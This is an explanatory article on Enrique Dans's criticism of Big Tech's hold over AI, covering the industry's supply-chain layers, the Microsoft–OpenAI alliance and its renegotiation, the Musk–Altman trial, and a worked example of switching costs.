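# Enrique Dans on Big Tech concentration in AI and the Microsoft–OpenAI alliance

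## Enrique Dans and the companies behind AI

Enrique Dans, born in La Coruña in 1965, is professor of innovation at IE University in Madrid and comments regularly on technology in the Spanish press. He has written repeatedly about the power of Big Tech, the largest US technology companies (chiefly Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia), and objects to their hold over artificial intelligence. He has extended this criticism to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which Microsoft is a major investor, and warns that OpenAI could itself become a dominant platform.

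According to *Enrique Dans*, the CV on his website, Dans first taught at IE in 1990 and received his doctorate in management from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2000. He has published on his blog every day since February 2003 and posts English versions on the publishing platform Medium. He also writes a weekly column for Invertia, the business section of the online newspaper El Español. The CV lists some ties that bear on his subject: a seat on El Español's board from 2015 to 2020 and an undated role as a "Key Opinion Leader" for Huawei, a Chinese company that competes with the American giants in cloud computing.

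Dans's blog posts and columns are opinion pieces, not market studies. A typical example is *No, esos no son los "arquitectos" de la inteligencia artificial* ("No, those are not the 'architects' of artificial intelligence"; Dans, 2025), which Invertia labelled "Opinión". Time magazine had just named the "architects of AI" its people of the year. Dans saw the choice as a symptom of something worse, the acceptance of technological power in the hands of a few unelected executives. He asked what it means for a democracy when profit-seeking companies design and control "the cognitive infrastructure of the future", and he called for less hero worship and more politics. He cited no market share, price or contract, because his argument was about legitimacy. Whether a few companies do control AI is a separate, factual question, and the answer varies considerably across the industry.

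### The five layers of the AI industry

The usual description of the AI industry comes from *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), a paper by two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The paper divides the industry into five layers, each of which supplies the next: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications.

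**Chips.** AI developers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of them. Gambacorta and Shreeti put its share above 90%, while SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race*, a study by a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, cites a range of 80% to 95%. Nvidia had a head start because it already made GPUs for video games, whose graphics need the same kind of parallel calculation. It also has CUDA, the software programmers use to get the most out of its GPUs. CUDA is the industry standard and works only with Nvidia's chips, so developers who move to a rival such as AMD have to give up familiar tools.

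Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres, up 110% in a year. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a gross margin of 74.8%, so about three quarters of each dollar of sales remained after the direct cost of the goods. A margin that high could reflect market power or a shortage, and the two are hard to tell apart when sales have doubled in a year. Nvidia's customers are also concentrated. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing, attributes $60.1 billion of the data-centre sales to "hyperscale" buyers, the operators of the largest data centres. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips, so some of Nvidia's best customers are also working on substitutes.

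Cloud providers rent out compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Amazon is the largest, ahead of Microsoft (whose service is Azure) and Google. SOMO calculates that the three companies spent €672 billion on land, buildings and equipment between 2015 and 2024, although Amazon's part presumably includes warehouses as well as data centres. These fixed costs favour the incumbents, which can spread them over millions of customers, while a newcomer has to find comparable sums before it has any.

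The cost of leaving also keeps customers with their cloud provider, which economists call lock-in. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their systems. In *Big techs’ AI empire*, Gambacorta and Shreeti cite research showing that the big three charge more than the transfer costs them and more than smaller competitors charge. The providers also bundle services at a discount and use proprietary software that does not carry over to another cloud. A company that has stored ten years of records with Amazon therefore has a reason to run its AI there too, even if a rival charges less.

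The cloud market looks more concentrated when only rented infrastructure, the segment that matters most for AI, is counted. Conversable Economist's *the ai market ecosystem* (2025), a blog post that quotes the longer paper behind the BIS economists' brief, gives Amazon 31% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%. For rented infrastructure alone, the paper puts the three companies' combined share at nearly 74% in 2023. Gartner (2025), a market research firm, puts it at about 70% for the same year.

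The newest figures come from another research firm, Synergy Research Group, which tracks business spending on cloud infrastructure services. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) showed the three companies' combined share rising from 61% to 62% to 63% over two years. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026, which add up to 61% again.

| Source | Market and period | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | All three |
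|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Rented infrastructure, 2023 | 39.0% | 23.0% | 8.2% | 70.2% |
| Gartner | Rented infrastructure, 2024 | 37.7% | 23.9% | 9.0% | 70.6% |
| Synergy Research Group | Cloud infrastructure services, Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| Haranas | Cloud infrastructure services, Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

I would not read much into two points, some of which may be rounding.

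The market grew by 55% in that year, to $168 billion a quarter, so the three companies took in far more money with a slightly smaller share. The order among them is less settled, since Amazon lost three points and Google gained three. Synergy's ranking also now includes SpaceX (which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI) at 3% and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at 2%. But a company that is new to the ranking does not always add a new source of compute. Gambacorta and Shreeti noted in 2025 that Amazon invested in Anthropic on the condition that it use Amazon's cloud.

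**Training data.** Models learn from text, images, audio and video, much of which developers took from the public web. As new public material runs short, they are turning to private collections that they license, buy or already own. Google and Meta are strong here, and Microsoft is not far behind. Gambacorta and Shreeti list the services that supply this data: Search, Gmail and Maps for Google; Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for Meta; and Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft 365 for Microsoft. The companies have rewritten their terms of use to allow training on such data. More users produce more data, which can improve the product and attract more users, but the two economists say that the effect varies by application and that extra data may bring diminishing returns.

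**Foundation models.** A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can build many products on. Some makers sell access to their models as a service. Others, including Meta with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Of the four layers that feed into applications, this one looks the most open to competition. The paper that Conversable Economist quotes counts more than 300 models from 14 firms, although OpenAI's GPT-4 alone took 69% of generative AI revenue in 2023. Training often costs over $100 million, which keeps most companies out, but DeepSeek reportedly trained a competitive model for much less. The leaders in 2025 were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, of which only Google and Meta are Big Tech companies.

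**Applications** are the products people use, such as chatbots and coding assistants. Thousands of companies can make them, but one product may still come to dominate a narrow market. ChatGPT had 60% of chatbot visits in 2024. Big Tech's advantage here is distribution. Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant into office software that companies already pay for, and Google puts its Gemini model into search results. A start-up with an equally good assistant has to persuade each customer to adopt it.

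Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, mapped the 20 largest AI firms and found Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta active in most or all of the five layers. From companies' annual filings, they also estimated that the listed US giants each worked in about two layers in the early 2000s and in three to four more recently. A company can count as active in a layer without selling anything there, because the map includes products that a company builds only for itself. Meta, for example, is a giant in data but does not appear in Synergy's cloud ranking.

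Still, breadth can reinforce itself. A company with its own cloud can train better models, the models bring in users, and the users generate data for the next model. Gambacorta and Shreeti call this the "cloud-model-data loop". Frost and colleagues point out that integration can also lower costs and speed up innovation, and they describe present competition among the giants as fierce. But they worry about what comes later, because industries of this kind tend to begin with fierce competition and end with few survivors.

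### How far the start-ups depend on Big Tech

Two of the leading model-makers are newcomers, which might be expected to reduce Big Tech's dominance. SOMO tested that idea on the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups, using figures up to June 2025. It traced the chips, computing infrastructure, data sources, data workers and capital each company used, then looked at how the start-ups sold their models.

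Eleven of the 12 used Nvidia chips. Ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for the infrastructure to train and run their models, and nine sold their models through those three companies' platforms. Some start-ups also used chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the smaller designer Cerebras, but these seemed to supplement Nvidia's products rather than replace them.

Among the exceptions, xAI, which has a very rich owner, built a huge data centre in Memphis. The German company Aleph Alpha built a modest one and rented the rest from providers outside the big three. Hugging Face, which hosts and shares AI models, trained its Bloom model on a French public supercomputer but used Amazon's machines for another model, StarCoder. Of the three start-ups that did not sell through the big platforms, two (Inflection and Adept) had lost most of their staff to Microsoft and Amazon respectively. Hugging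 Face may not stay independent either, since Nvidia has agreed to acquire it, according to secwatch.observer.

The platforms matter because a customer's existing cloud contract can determine which AI it buys. SOMO gives the example of the European Parliament, which chose Anthropic's Claude for its historical archives. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the Parliament had considered only models available on Amazon's cloud, because the EU institutions already had a procurement agreement with Amazon.

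These counts support Dans's general picture better than any single market share does, because they include companies that look like competitors but pay Big Tech for their inputs. However, a count of Nvidia users does not measure how much each start-up would lose by switching, and 12 companies are a small sample in a market that changes this fast. The dependence is also mutual. *Mapa de poder de la IA*, a September 2026 article in the Spanish economics magazine Alternativas económicas, describes new laboratories that need Big Tech's money, infrastructure and users, and Big Tech companies that need the laboratories to expand their own business.

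### Three legal tools

Merger control is the official review of deals that give one company control or strong influence over another. Regulators can approve a deal, attach conditions or block it. In AI, it is often hard to decide whether a partnership counts as a merger, because an investor can gain influence over a start-up without buying it.

Abuse of dominance occurs when a company with market power unlawfully shuts out rivals or exploits customers, for example by imposing unfair contract terms or discriminating between customers. A large market share is not unlawful in itself, so an authority has to show both that the company is dominant and that it misused its position.

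Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission designates certain very large platforms as gatekeepers, based on their size and their importance as a route between businesses and users. A gatekeeper must then follow a set list of duties, including limits on favouring its own services over rivals', even if no one has proved an abuse.

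## The alliance between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, and a few months before the deal it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. By 2023 Microsoft had pledged about $13 billion and was selling OpenAI's models through its cloud and office software. The companies have since rewritten their terms several times, and in April 2026 they made the partnership non-exclusive.

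### How the deal worked

Castor and Gerard, in *Pivot to AI*, a critical blog post from November 2023, break the $13 billion into three parts: $1 billion in 2019, another $2 billion over the next few years, and a pledge of $10 billion in January 2023. Part of that pledge was credits for computing time on Azure, and OpenAI had not yet drawn all of it. OpenAI could spend these credits only with Microsoft, so some of Microsoft's investment paid for the use of its own cloud.

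OpenAI agreed to use Azure as its only cloud provider. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months, and OpenAI had no data centres of its own. Microsoft built the machines, and OpenAI trained its models on them.

According to Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, Microsoft also held a perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, including the source code and the models' trained parameters. The licence excluded only artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so in principle it could cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models.

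OpenAI gave Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%, and Microsoft gave OpenAI a share of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models on Azure. Businesses could buy access to GPT-4 from either company, so the partners competed for the same customers from early on.

The alliance let OpenAI train models at the largest scale without first raising the money for data centres. Microsoft got a leading model without having to develop one, and used it in the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistant. But OpenAI now relied on one company for most of its compute and much of its capital. Microsoft, in turn, had built its main AI products on the work of a laboratory that it did not control and where it had no board seat.

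### Dans on Nadella's Microsoft

Dans admired Microsoft before it had any stake in OpenAI, but he had earlier been one of its critics. *¿Quo vadis, Microsoft?*, an article in the magazine PC Actual that was on Dans's IE web page by 2006, described a company that had more than 90% of the market for many of its products and faced growing criticism from inside and outside. In a May 2019 post called *Sobre la Microsoft de Satya Nadella* ("On Satya Nadella's Microsoft"), Dans recalled spending many years attacking the company's strategy under Steve Ballmer, whom he considered one of the worst executives in the world. He had come to admire how the company rebuilt its corporate culture under Nadella, who became chief executive in 2014.

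Dans's opinion of Microsoft had been improving for some time. In 2018 he wrote that the company had become interesting again and was recovering the value that Ballmer, an "incompetent hooligan", had destroyed. When Microsoft bought GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, he wrote in his headline that the company had gone from hating open source to being committed to it. In March 2023, two months after the $10 billion pledge, he published a post on how Microsoft had stopped being a boring seller of boxed software.

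Dans was praising Microsoft's management and culture, and that praise has held up. Two months after his 2019 post, Microsoft paid an outside laboratory for its most important technology, behaving very differently from the company he used to attack. But this doesn't show that Microsoft has less market power. Better management may make a dominant company harder to compete with, and Dans's later concern about concentration applies to Nadella's Microsoft at least as much as to Ballmer's.

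### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told him by video call. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned. By Sunday the board had confirmed that Altman would not return, and late that night Nadella announced that both men would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to run a new research team. In the same message, reproduced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), he said Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI.

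Dans responded with *Y el premio es… para ese señor de Redmond!* ("And the prize goes to… that gentleman from Redmond!"), referring to Nadella and the town where Microsoft has its headquarters. He called the affair an astonishing soap opera that had just taken an impressive turn.

Many others also saw Microsoft as the winner that day. TechCentral ran an agency report headlined *Against the odds, Microsoft emerges as the big winner* (2023). Fortune (2023) thought Microsoft had the best of both worlds, with a powerful stake in OpenAI and two of OpenAI's founders as employees. Stratechery made the fullest argument. Microsoft already had the right to use OpenAI's code and models but might have lacked the people to develop them further, and now those people seemed to be on their way. Stratechery concluded that one could argue Microsoft had just acquired OpenAI for nothing and without any risk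 of an antitrust lawsuit.

Altman's planned move to Microsoft lasted about two days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned, and by Wednesday he was chief executive of OpenAI again. If the prize for Microsoft was Altman and his team, it never got them.

Dans was still right that Microsoft had the leverage. The employees' threat worked because Microsoft had jobs and computing power to offer them, and OpenAI could not easily have carried on without Microsoft. The San Juan Daily Star noted at the time that OpenAI remained highly dependent on Microsoft for the computing power to run its models. After Altman's return, Microsoft also got a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

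But the weekend had also revealed a weakness in Microsoft's position. Runtime's *Microsoft doubles down on Sam Altman* pointed out that Microsoft had bet the company on technology it didn't own, and that a handful of directors had nearly wrecked the bet without consulting it. The Ringer's *OpenAI Tried to Fire Sam Altman. It Only Made Him More Powerful* (2023) presents Altman as the winner, which fits later events better than Dans's choice. Altman returned to a company whose staff had shown they would leave with him, and over the next two and a half years he negotiated an end to much of Microsoft's hold on it.

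Dans (2023) published his weekly column, *La IA, los accels y los decels*, in the early hours of 22 November, the day Altman got his job back. He called the dismissal a pathetic story of bad management and placed it within a larger battle between "accels", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and "decels", who want to slow it down. He also described the market for AI products as "brutally competitive", which contrasts with his later description of an industry controlled by a few companies.

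### Copilot's other suppliers

Dans wrote about Copilot's move away from OpenAI's models in late 2024. GitHub's version of Copilot, which helps programmers write code, began offering models from Anthropic and Google that October. In December, Reuters reported that Microsoft was working to add its own and other companies' models to the office version, to cut costs and rely less on OpenAI.

The idea of Microsoft using another company's models was still contentious in mid-2025, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information. Microsoft's customers had found Copilot full of bugs and weak at automating tasks in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then one of Microsoft's division presidents, proposed that the company pay Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he recalled. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models, so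 it would be paying a competitor for something it was supposed to have.

Nadella was won over. Copilot began offering Anthropic's Claude in September 2025, and by October 2026 it had a router, software that sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft itself. Lamanna now runs Office and Copilot, and people inside Microsoft talk about him as a possible successor to Nadella.

The shift that Dans identified in 2024 did take place, although Microsoft still uses OpenAI's models. Its effect on concentration is less clear. Anthropic gained access to Microsoft's office customers, and OpenAI lost its privileged place there. Microsoft, which owns the router, can now decide how much work each supplier gets. In November 2025 it also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft had made much the same exchange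 of investment for cloud business with OpenAI.

### The end of exclusivity

OpenAI was also looking for other partners, mainly because it wanted more compute than Microsoft would supply. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. On the same day, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in exchange for a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now take new computing work elsewhere, but only after offering it to Microsoft.

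OpenAI quickly signed contracts with other suppliers. It reached a deal with CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs, in March 2025, and reportedly added Google's cloud a few months later. Its agreement with Oracle was reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years. In November it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. Unlike Oracle and CoreWeave, Google and Amazon lead the cloud market alongside Microsoft. OpenAI therefore reduced its dependence on Microsoft partly by becoming a customer of Microsoft's two largest rivals.

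The relationship was at its worst in June 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, which required Microsoft's consent, and the two could not agree on the size of Microsoft's stake. They also disagreed over Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI planned to buy and whose technology it did not want Microsoft to have. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed the drastic step of accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, asking the federal government to review the contract and campaigning against it in public. The companies responded with a joint statement that they were still talking and optimistic about working together for years to come.

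The episode lends some support to Dans's general view of Big Tech, since the complaint would have come from the company that knew the contract best. But it is weak evidence of unlawful conduct. OpenAI had accepted the terms when it needed the money, and in June 2025 it had an obvious reason to threaten Microsoft, whose approval it still needed to restructure.

They settled the matter by contract on 28 October 2025. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026) describes a partnership that had set off the AI boom and frayed under pressure in 2025, and the new terms gave each side more room:

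- Microsoft received about 27% of the restructured company, a stake then worth some $135 billion, or roughly ten times what it had pledged.
- OpenAI committed itself to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI. An independent panel, and no longer OpenAI's board alone, would have to confirm that it had.
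- Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

OpenAI's API products, which developers use to build its models into their own software, stayed exclusive to Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

The agreement of 27 April 2026 made the partnership non-exclusive. Dellinger (2026) wrote in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* that the companies had not officially broken up but had left the door "very open" to new partnerships. In early June, Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft had its own advanced models and was free to compete directly with OpenAI.

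OpenAI got out of an exclusive contract with Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world, in a little over a year and without a ruling from any court or regulator. That would have surprised anyone who concluded in November 2023 that Microsoft had in effect taken over OpenAI. But OpenAI had unusual bargaining power, because it made the best-known AI product in the world and Microsoft's rivals were eager to sell it compute. A smaller start-up tied to a single cloud provider could not expect to do the same.

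### The Musk–Altman trial

While Microsoft and OpenAI were drifting apart, Elon Musk sued them both, along with Altman and Brockman. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, argued that it had violated a charitable trust by changing from a non-profit laboratory to a for-profit company. According to AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, he wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the restructuring reversed, and up to $134 billion in "wrongful gains" returned to OpenAI's non-profit foundation. OpenAI called the suit baseless and said Musk had filed it to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI.

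Altman testified on 12 May 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he rejected the accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that only a for-profit company could have raised the money OpenAI needed. The jury found against Musk the following week. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) valued his claim at $150 billion. The jurors rejected the suit because he had filed it too late (The Standard CIO, 2026), and did not decide whether he was right about the charity.

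Dans's post on the case, also from May 2026, is called *Musk contra Altman* ("Musk versus Altman"), and its subtitle describes the trial as burying the idealism of artificial intelligence. Dans wrote that Silicon Valley had tried for years to sell the public an almost messianic story about a small group of visionaries building the technology. He had objected to a similarly flattering story about a few powerful people five months earlier, in his post on Time's "architects of AI."

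On 5 May, Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) drew the same lesson as Dans and reported that one insider had acknowledged his stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm might be worth more than $20 billion, perhaps closer to $30 billion. Sums that large make the mission hard to take at face value, whatever the jury thought about deadlines. The verdict neither confirms nor refutes Dans's reading, because his point was about motives and public image.

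I would date the end of OpenAI's idealism earlier, though, to 2019, when it gave up the pure non-profit model by creating a for-profit subsidiary and took its first billion dollars from Microsoft. If Altman is right that no charity could have paid for the compute, the high fixed costs of AI did more to end that idealism than anyone's conduct in court.

### Microsoft's defence

Nadella has called the alliance a "pro-competition partnership", and there is a reasonable case for this. Google had its own chips, cloud, models and billions of users, and a small laboratory could hardly have challenged it alone. With Microsoft's money and data centres, OpenAI became a serious competitor to Google, and Microsoft's search engine and office software gained features that Google had to respond to.

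The case for the funding is stronger than the case for the exclusivity. Microsoft could have invested in OpenAI without being its only cloud provider, and until January 2025 the contract kept Amazon and Google from competing for one of the world's largest computing customers. Still, an investor that spends billions on specialised data centres needs some assurance that the customer will stay. Competition authorities, several of which have looked at the alliance, should decide how much assurance is reasonable.

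In June 2026 Nadella himself warned against concentration in AI. He did so in a short essay on X, which Dans (2026), in *Satya Nadella está haciendo la pregunta correcta*, thought might contain the most important idea in AI at the moment. Nadella argued that a company's future depends on combining its "human capital", the knowledge, judgement and relationships of its people, with "token capital", the AI capability it builds for itself. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process.)

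The warning may be sincere, but it also suits Microsoft, which sells the cloud and tools that companies need to build their own AI capability. By then Microsoft also had its own models to sell and had just become free to compete with OpenAI. Because it offers models from several makers, it has little to lose by advising companies not to depend on one.

Microsoft still depends on OpenAI for revenue. On 29 October, after Microsoft's results for the quarter that ended in September, Vallejo (2026) reported in *OpenAI ya supone el 11% de los ingresos de Microsoft* that OpenAI accounted for 11% of the company's revenue. He called this both good and bad news. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer reaches 10% of its revenue, because investors need to know what would happen if that customer left. OpenAI cannot leave soon because it still has Azure commitments to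 honour, but it now has other suppliers and is free to look for more. Microsoft also competes with OpenAI, although it owns more than a quarter of it.

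## OpenAI as the next dominant platform

On 5 November 2025, eight days after OpenAI and Microsoft settled their new terms, Dans published a column titled *Con OpenAI repetimos la historia de las Big Tech* ("With OpenAI we are repeating the history of Big Tech") (Dans, 2025). He argued that OpenAI was gaining power in the same way the older tech giants had, and that its dominance, if it came, might be irreversible.

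### From heavy spending to "too big to fail"

OpenAI and its partners were spending heavily on data centres, specialised chips and scarce engineers, which Dans thought "brutally" raised the barriers to entry.

In Dans's view, OpenAI wants to run a platform on which other companies build their products. He sees it using the same method as earlier tech giants: standardised models, mass distribution, reliance on the cloud and income from a widening range of services. Customers and developers come to depend on the platform and become locked in. He expects this to slow competition and create a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it supervises.

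Dans's argument ends with the idea of "too big to fail", a banking term for an institution whose collapse would do so much damage that a government feels obliged to rescue it. He noted that the big technology companies were spending enormous sums on AI and struggling to turn them into clearly growing revenue. If OpenAI failed, he wrote, the harm could spread to everyone who relied on its models, infrastructure or alliances. As the company became more indispensable, its mistakes could more easily cause a crisis for the whole sector.

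This step is most convincing for OpenAI's suppliers. If OpenAI could no longer pay for the computing it has promised to buy, Microsoft and Oracle would be left with data centres built for it and would lose money. OpenAI's users could move to Claude or Gemini, so the harm to them would depend on how hard it was to switch. Dans treats the two groups together. He also moves quickly from the harm OpenAI's failure would cause to a government rescue, although a government could let the shareholders lose everything while a new owner kept the service running.

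Ordinary savers could be exposed too, because funds that track a stock index have to buy shares in the companies in it. In June 2026, S&P Dow Jones Indices refused to relax its rules to let newly listed giants join the S&P 500 sooner. Dans wrote about the decision in "Indices are not a wish list".

In his November column, Dans warned that OpenAI was moving toward dominance, but he did not claim that it was already dominant. "Not all is lost," he wrote, because the public is more alert than it was when the older platforms grew, regulators are seriously concerned, and people now debate technological sovereignty, a country's ability to run essential technology without depending on foreign suppliers. He also accepted that OpenAI's ambition could push the industry and many economies forward.

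Some later events do not fit the warning well. In March 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, which Dans described as one of its most visible bets. He called the closure a strategic retreat and wrote in his headline that OpenAI had "executed" Sora to save itself. A company with a secure monopoly would not usually need to close a prominent product to save itself.

### What it costs to leave

Dans does not work through a case of lock-in, so the one here is illustrative and its figures are invented. A start-up sells law firms a tool that checks contracts. The tool uses one OpenAI model through Azure, and the start-up also keeps its customers' documents on Azure. It pays $20,000 a month for the model. A competitor of OpenAI offers an equally good model for half the price.

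The start-up first has to redo work. Its engineers have spent a year refining the instructions they give the model, and another model will respond to those instructions differently. They have also fine-tuned the old model, meaning they trained it further on their own examples. OpenAI keeps the fine-tuned version, so they must repeat the training elsewhere. If the tool searches documents by meaning, they also have to reprocess the whole archive, since each model represents text as numbers in its own way. Suppose all this costs $60,000.

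The start-up then has to test the new model on thousands of contracts for which it knows the correct answers, because the model may be just as accurate on average and still miss a kind of clause that the old one always caught. Some law firms will also want their own security review before they allow the change. The testing and reviews add $50,000. Moving to another cloud costs a further $40,000 for transfer fees, new security settings and a period of running both systems at once.

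| Choice | Cost of switching | Monthly saving | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at half the price, new cloud | $150,000 | $10,000 | 15 months |
| Model at a tenth of the price, new cloud | $150,000 | $18,000 | about 8 months |
| Model at a tenth of the price, same cloud | $110,000 | $18,000 | about 6 months |

At half the price, the start-up might reasonably stay with OpenAI, because in 15 months OpenAI could cut its own prices or release something better. At a tenth of the price, leaving makes much more sense, but the quickest way to recover the money is to switch models and stay on Microsoft's cloud.

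The customer can control some of these costs. In his June 2026 post on Nadella's essay, Dans warned that a company replacing its model risks losing behaviour, adaptation and accumulated learning. Nadella's solution was for the company to keep the experience of its "company veteran" in its own systems, where it would survive a change of model. Dans agreed but thought hardly any company's AI worked this way. The start-up in the example would spend much less on the first two items if it had kept its test contracts and its engineers' corrections in good order.

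### Chips and training data

OpenAI itself depends on suppliers, above all Nvidia. By February 2025 it was planning to design its own chip, but Dans was sceptical. Business Day's *OpenAI plans to cut Nvidia dependency with own AI chip* (2025) put the cost of a single version of an ambitious chip at $500 million, and said the necessary software and surrounding parts could double that. OpenAI's chip team was also smaller than Google's and Amazon's.

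OpenAI now has its own chip, Jalapeño. It did the core design itself, with help from the chip company Broadcom, and began testing the chip in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Jalapeño is designed for inference, which means running finished models to answer queries, and not for training new ones. In August, OpenAI published benchmarks in which Jalapeño outperformed chips from Nvidia and others. But Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the company expected to have only a limited number of systems in place that year.

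OpenAI still depends on Nvidia. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* presents Jalapeño as an option alongside its partners' chips, giving OpenAI more control over the cost of running its models. Altman said in February that he hoped to be a "gigantic customer" of Nvidia for a very long time, as Gallagher (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World*.

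Companies that design their own chips face the same shortages as everyone else. They compete for the most advanced factories, for packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory), for the memory itself and for lithography machines, which print the circuits. In Axios's *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026), the analyst Stacy Rasgon says a company starting a design now would wait three years for the finished chip.

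Jalapeño makes it harder for smaller laboratories to compete. Those that cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on designing a chip must keep paying Nvidia's prices, while OpenAI can serve its customers more cheaply. Although Dans doubted the chip, it is good evidence for what he later wrote about barriers to entry.

Dans was more hopeful about Arm, the British company that has long licensed its processor designs to other firms. In the title of a March 2026 post, he wrote that Arm's own chips "can change the balance of power" in AI. He wrote that Arm had held an almost perfect position for decades because it sold designs to its customers without competing head-on with them. It gave that up with the AGI CPU, a data-centre processor. King (2026), in *Arm to Sell Its Own Chips for First Time*, named Meta as the first major customer, and RedUSERS listed OpenAI as another early one.

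The balance between Arm, Intel and AMD is the most likely to change. Arm's chip is a central processor that works alongside accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs, which do most of an AI model's calculations, so it does little to reduce the need for them. TSMC in Taiwan makes the chip, along with many of the world's most advanced chips.

Dans has objected to training data practices mainly because he considers them unfair. In July 2026, OpenAI was considering giving 5% of its shares to the US government so that citizens could share in the profits of AI. Dans (2026), in *El 5% de Altman*, called this a tip. He wrote that OpenAI had built its models on books, journalism, code, research and conversations without asking or paying the millions of people who produced them. He preferred Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a public fund holding 50%, with voting rights, though he admitted that it raised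 enormous legal and practical problems.

The post is about who should benefit from AI, but its premise also matters for competition. OpenAI collected much of its data before publishers began to charge for it or block access, while a newcomer may now have to buy licences for similar material. Making every developer pay would be fairer to authors, but it could also protect the companies that can most easily afford it. A public stake in OpenAI would not solve that problem, and might give the government a reason to want OpenAI to stay dominant.

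### Dans's case for cheap models

Dans has often argued that a few companies will struggle to control AI. In May 2023 he asked whether so few companies could control a technology with falling barriers to entry. New companies had appeared within months of ChatGPT, and image generators such as Midjourney had quickly followed OpenAI's Dall·E. In *El futuro ecosistema de la IA* (Dans, 2023) he hoped that open-source alternatives would prevent a future of "lords of the algorithm". He thought regulation would decide the outcome, and feared that the EU's draft rules on licensing and certification would make open-source generative AI almost impossible.

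That forecast was partly right, since good open models did arrive. But Dans had described AI as a matter of data, which almost anyone could gather, and statistics, which anyone could learn. He left out compute, which became central to his argument in 2025. In 2023 he also had communities of creators in mind, but the open models he now praises come mostly from well-funded Chinese companies.

By November 2024, Dans had noticed how much large budgets mattered, but he thought they were becoming less important. He wrote in *De modelos a agentes* (Dans, 2024) that bigger models were bringing smaller gains and that developers were turning to agents, programs that carry out complex tasks on their own. He expected ingenuity to matter more for agents than data and cloud resources.

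Dans's best example came two months later, on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *El avance de la inteligencia artificial y sus complejas implicaciones* (Dans, 2025) described it as an open reasoning model that seemed to outdo the best Western ones. A week after that column, in *Inteligencia artificial* (Dans, 2025), he told companies not to worry about the upheaval. They could give OpenAI "the boot", install DeepSeek on their own machines and save some money, and if OpenAI released something better, they could try it and decide again. He also warned that if only American companies came to dominate, the market would resemble the existing Big Tech one, "closed" and "abusive".

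This is hard to reconcile with the lock-in he described later, but the two columns make more sense together if switching gets harder with time. In February 2025 Dans was addressing companies that were still deciding whether to adopt AI and had little to rebuild. By June 2026, when he warned about losing accumulated learning, many had spent a year or two fitting their work around a particular model. Dans does not explain the change.

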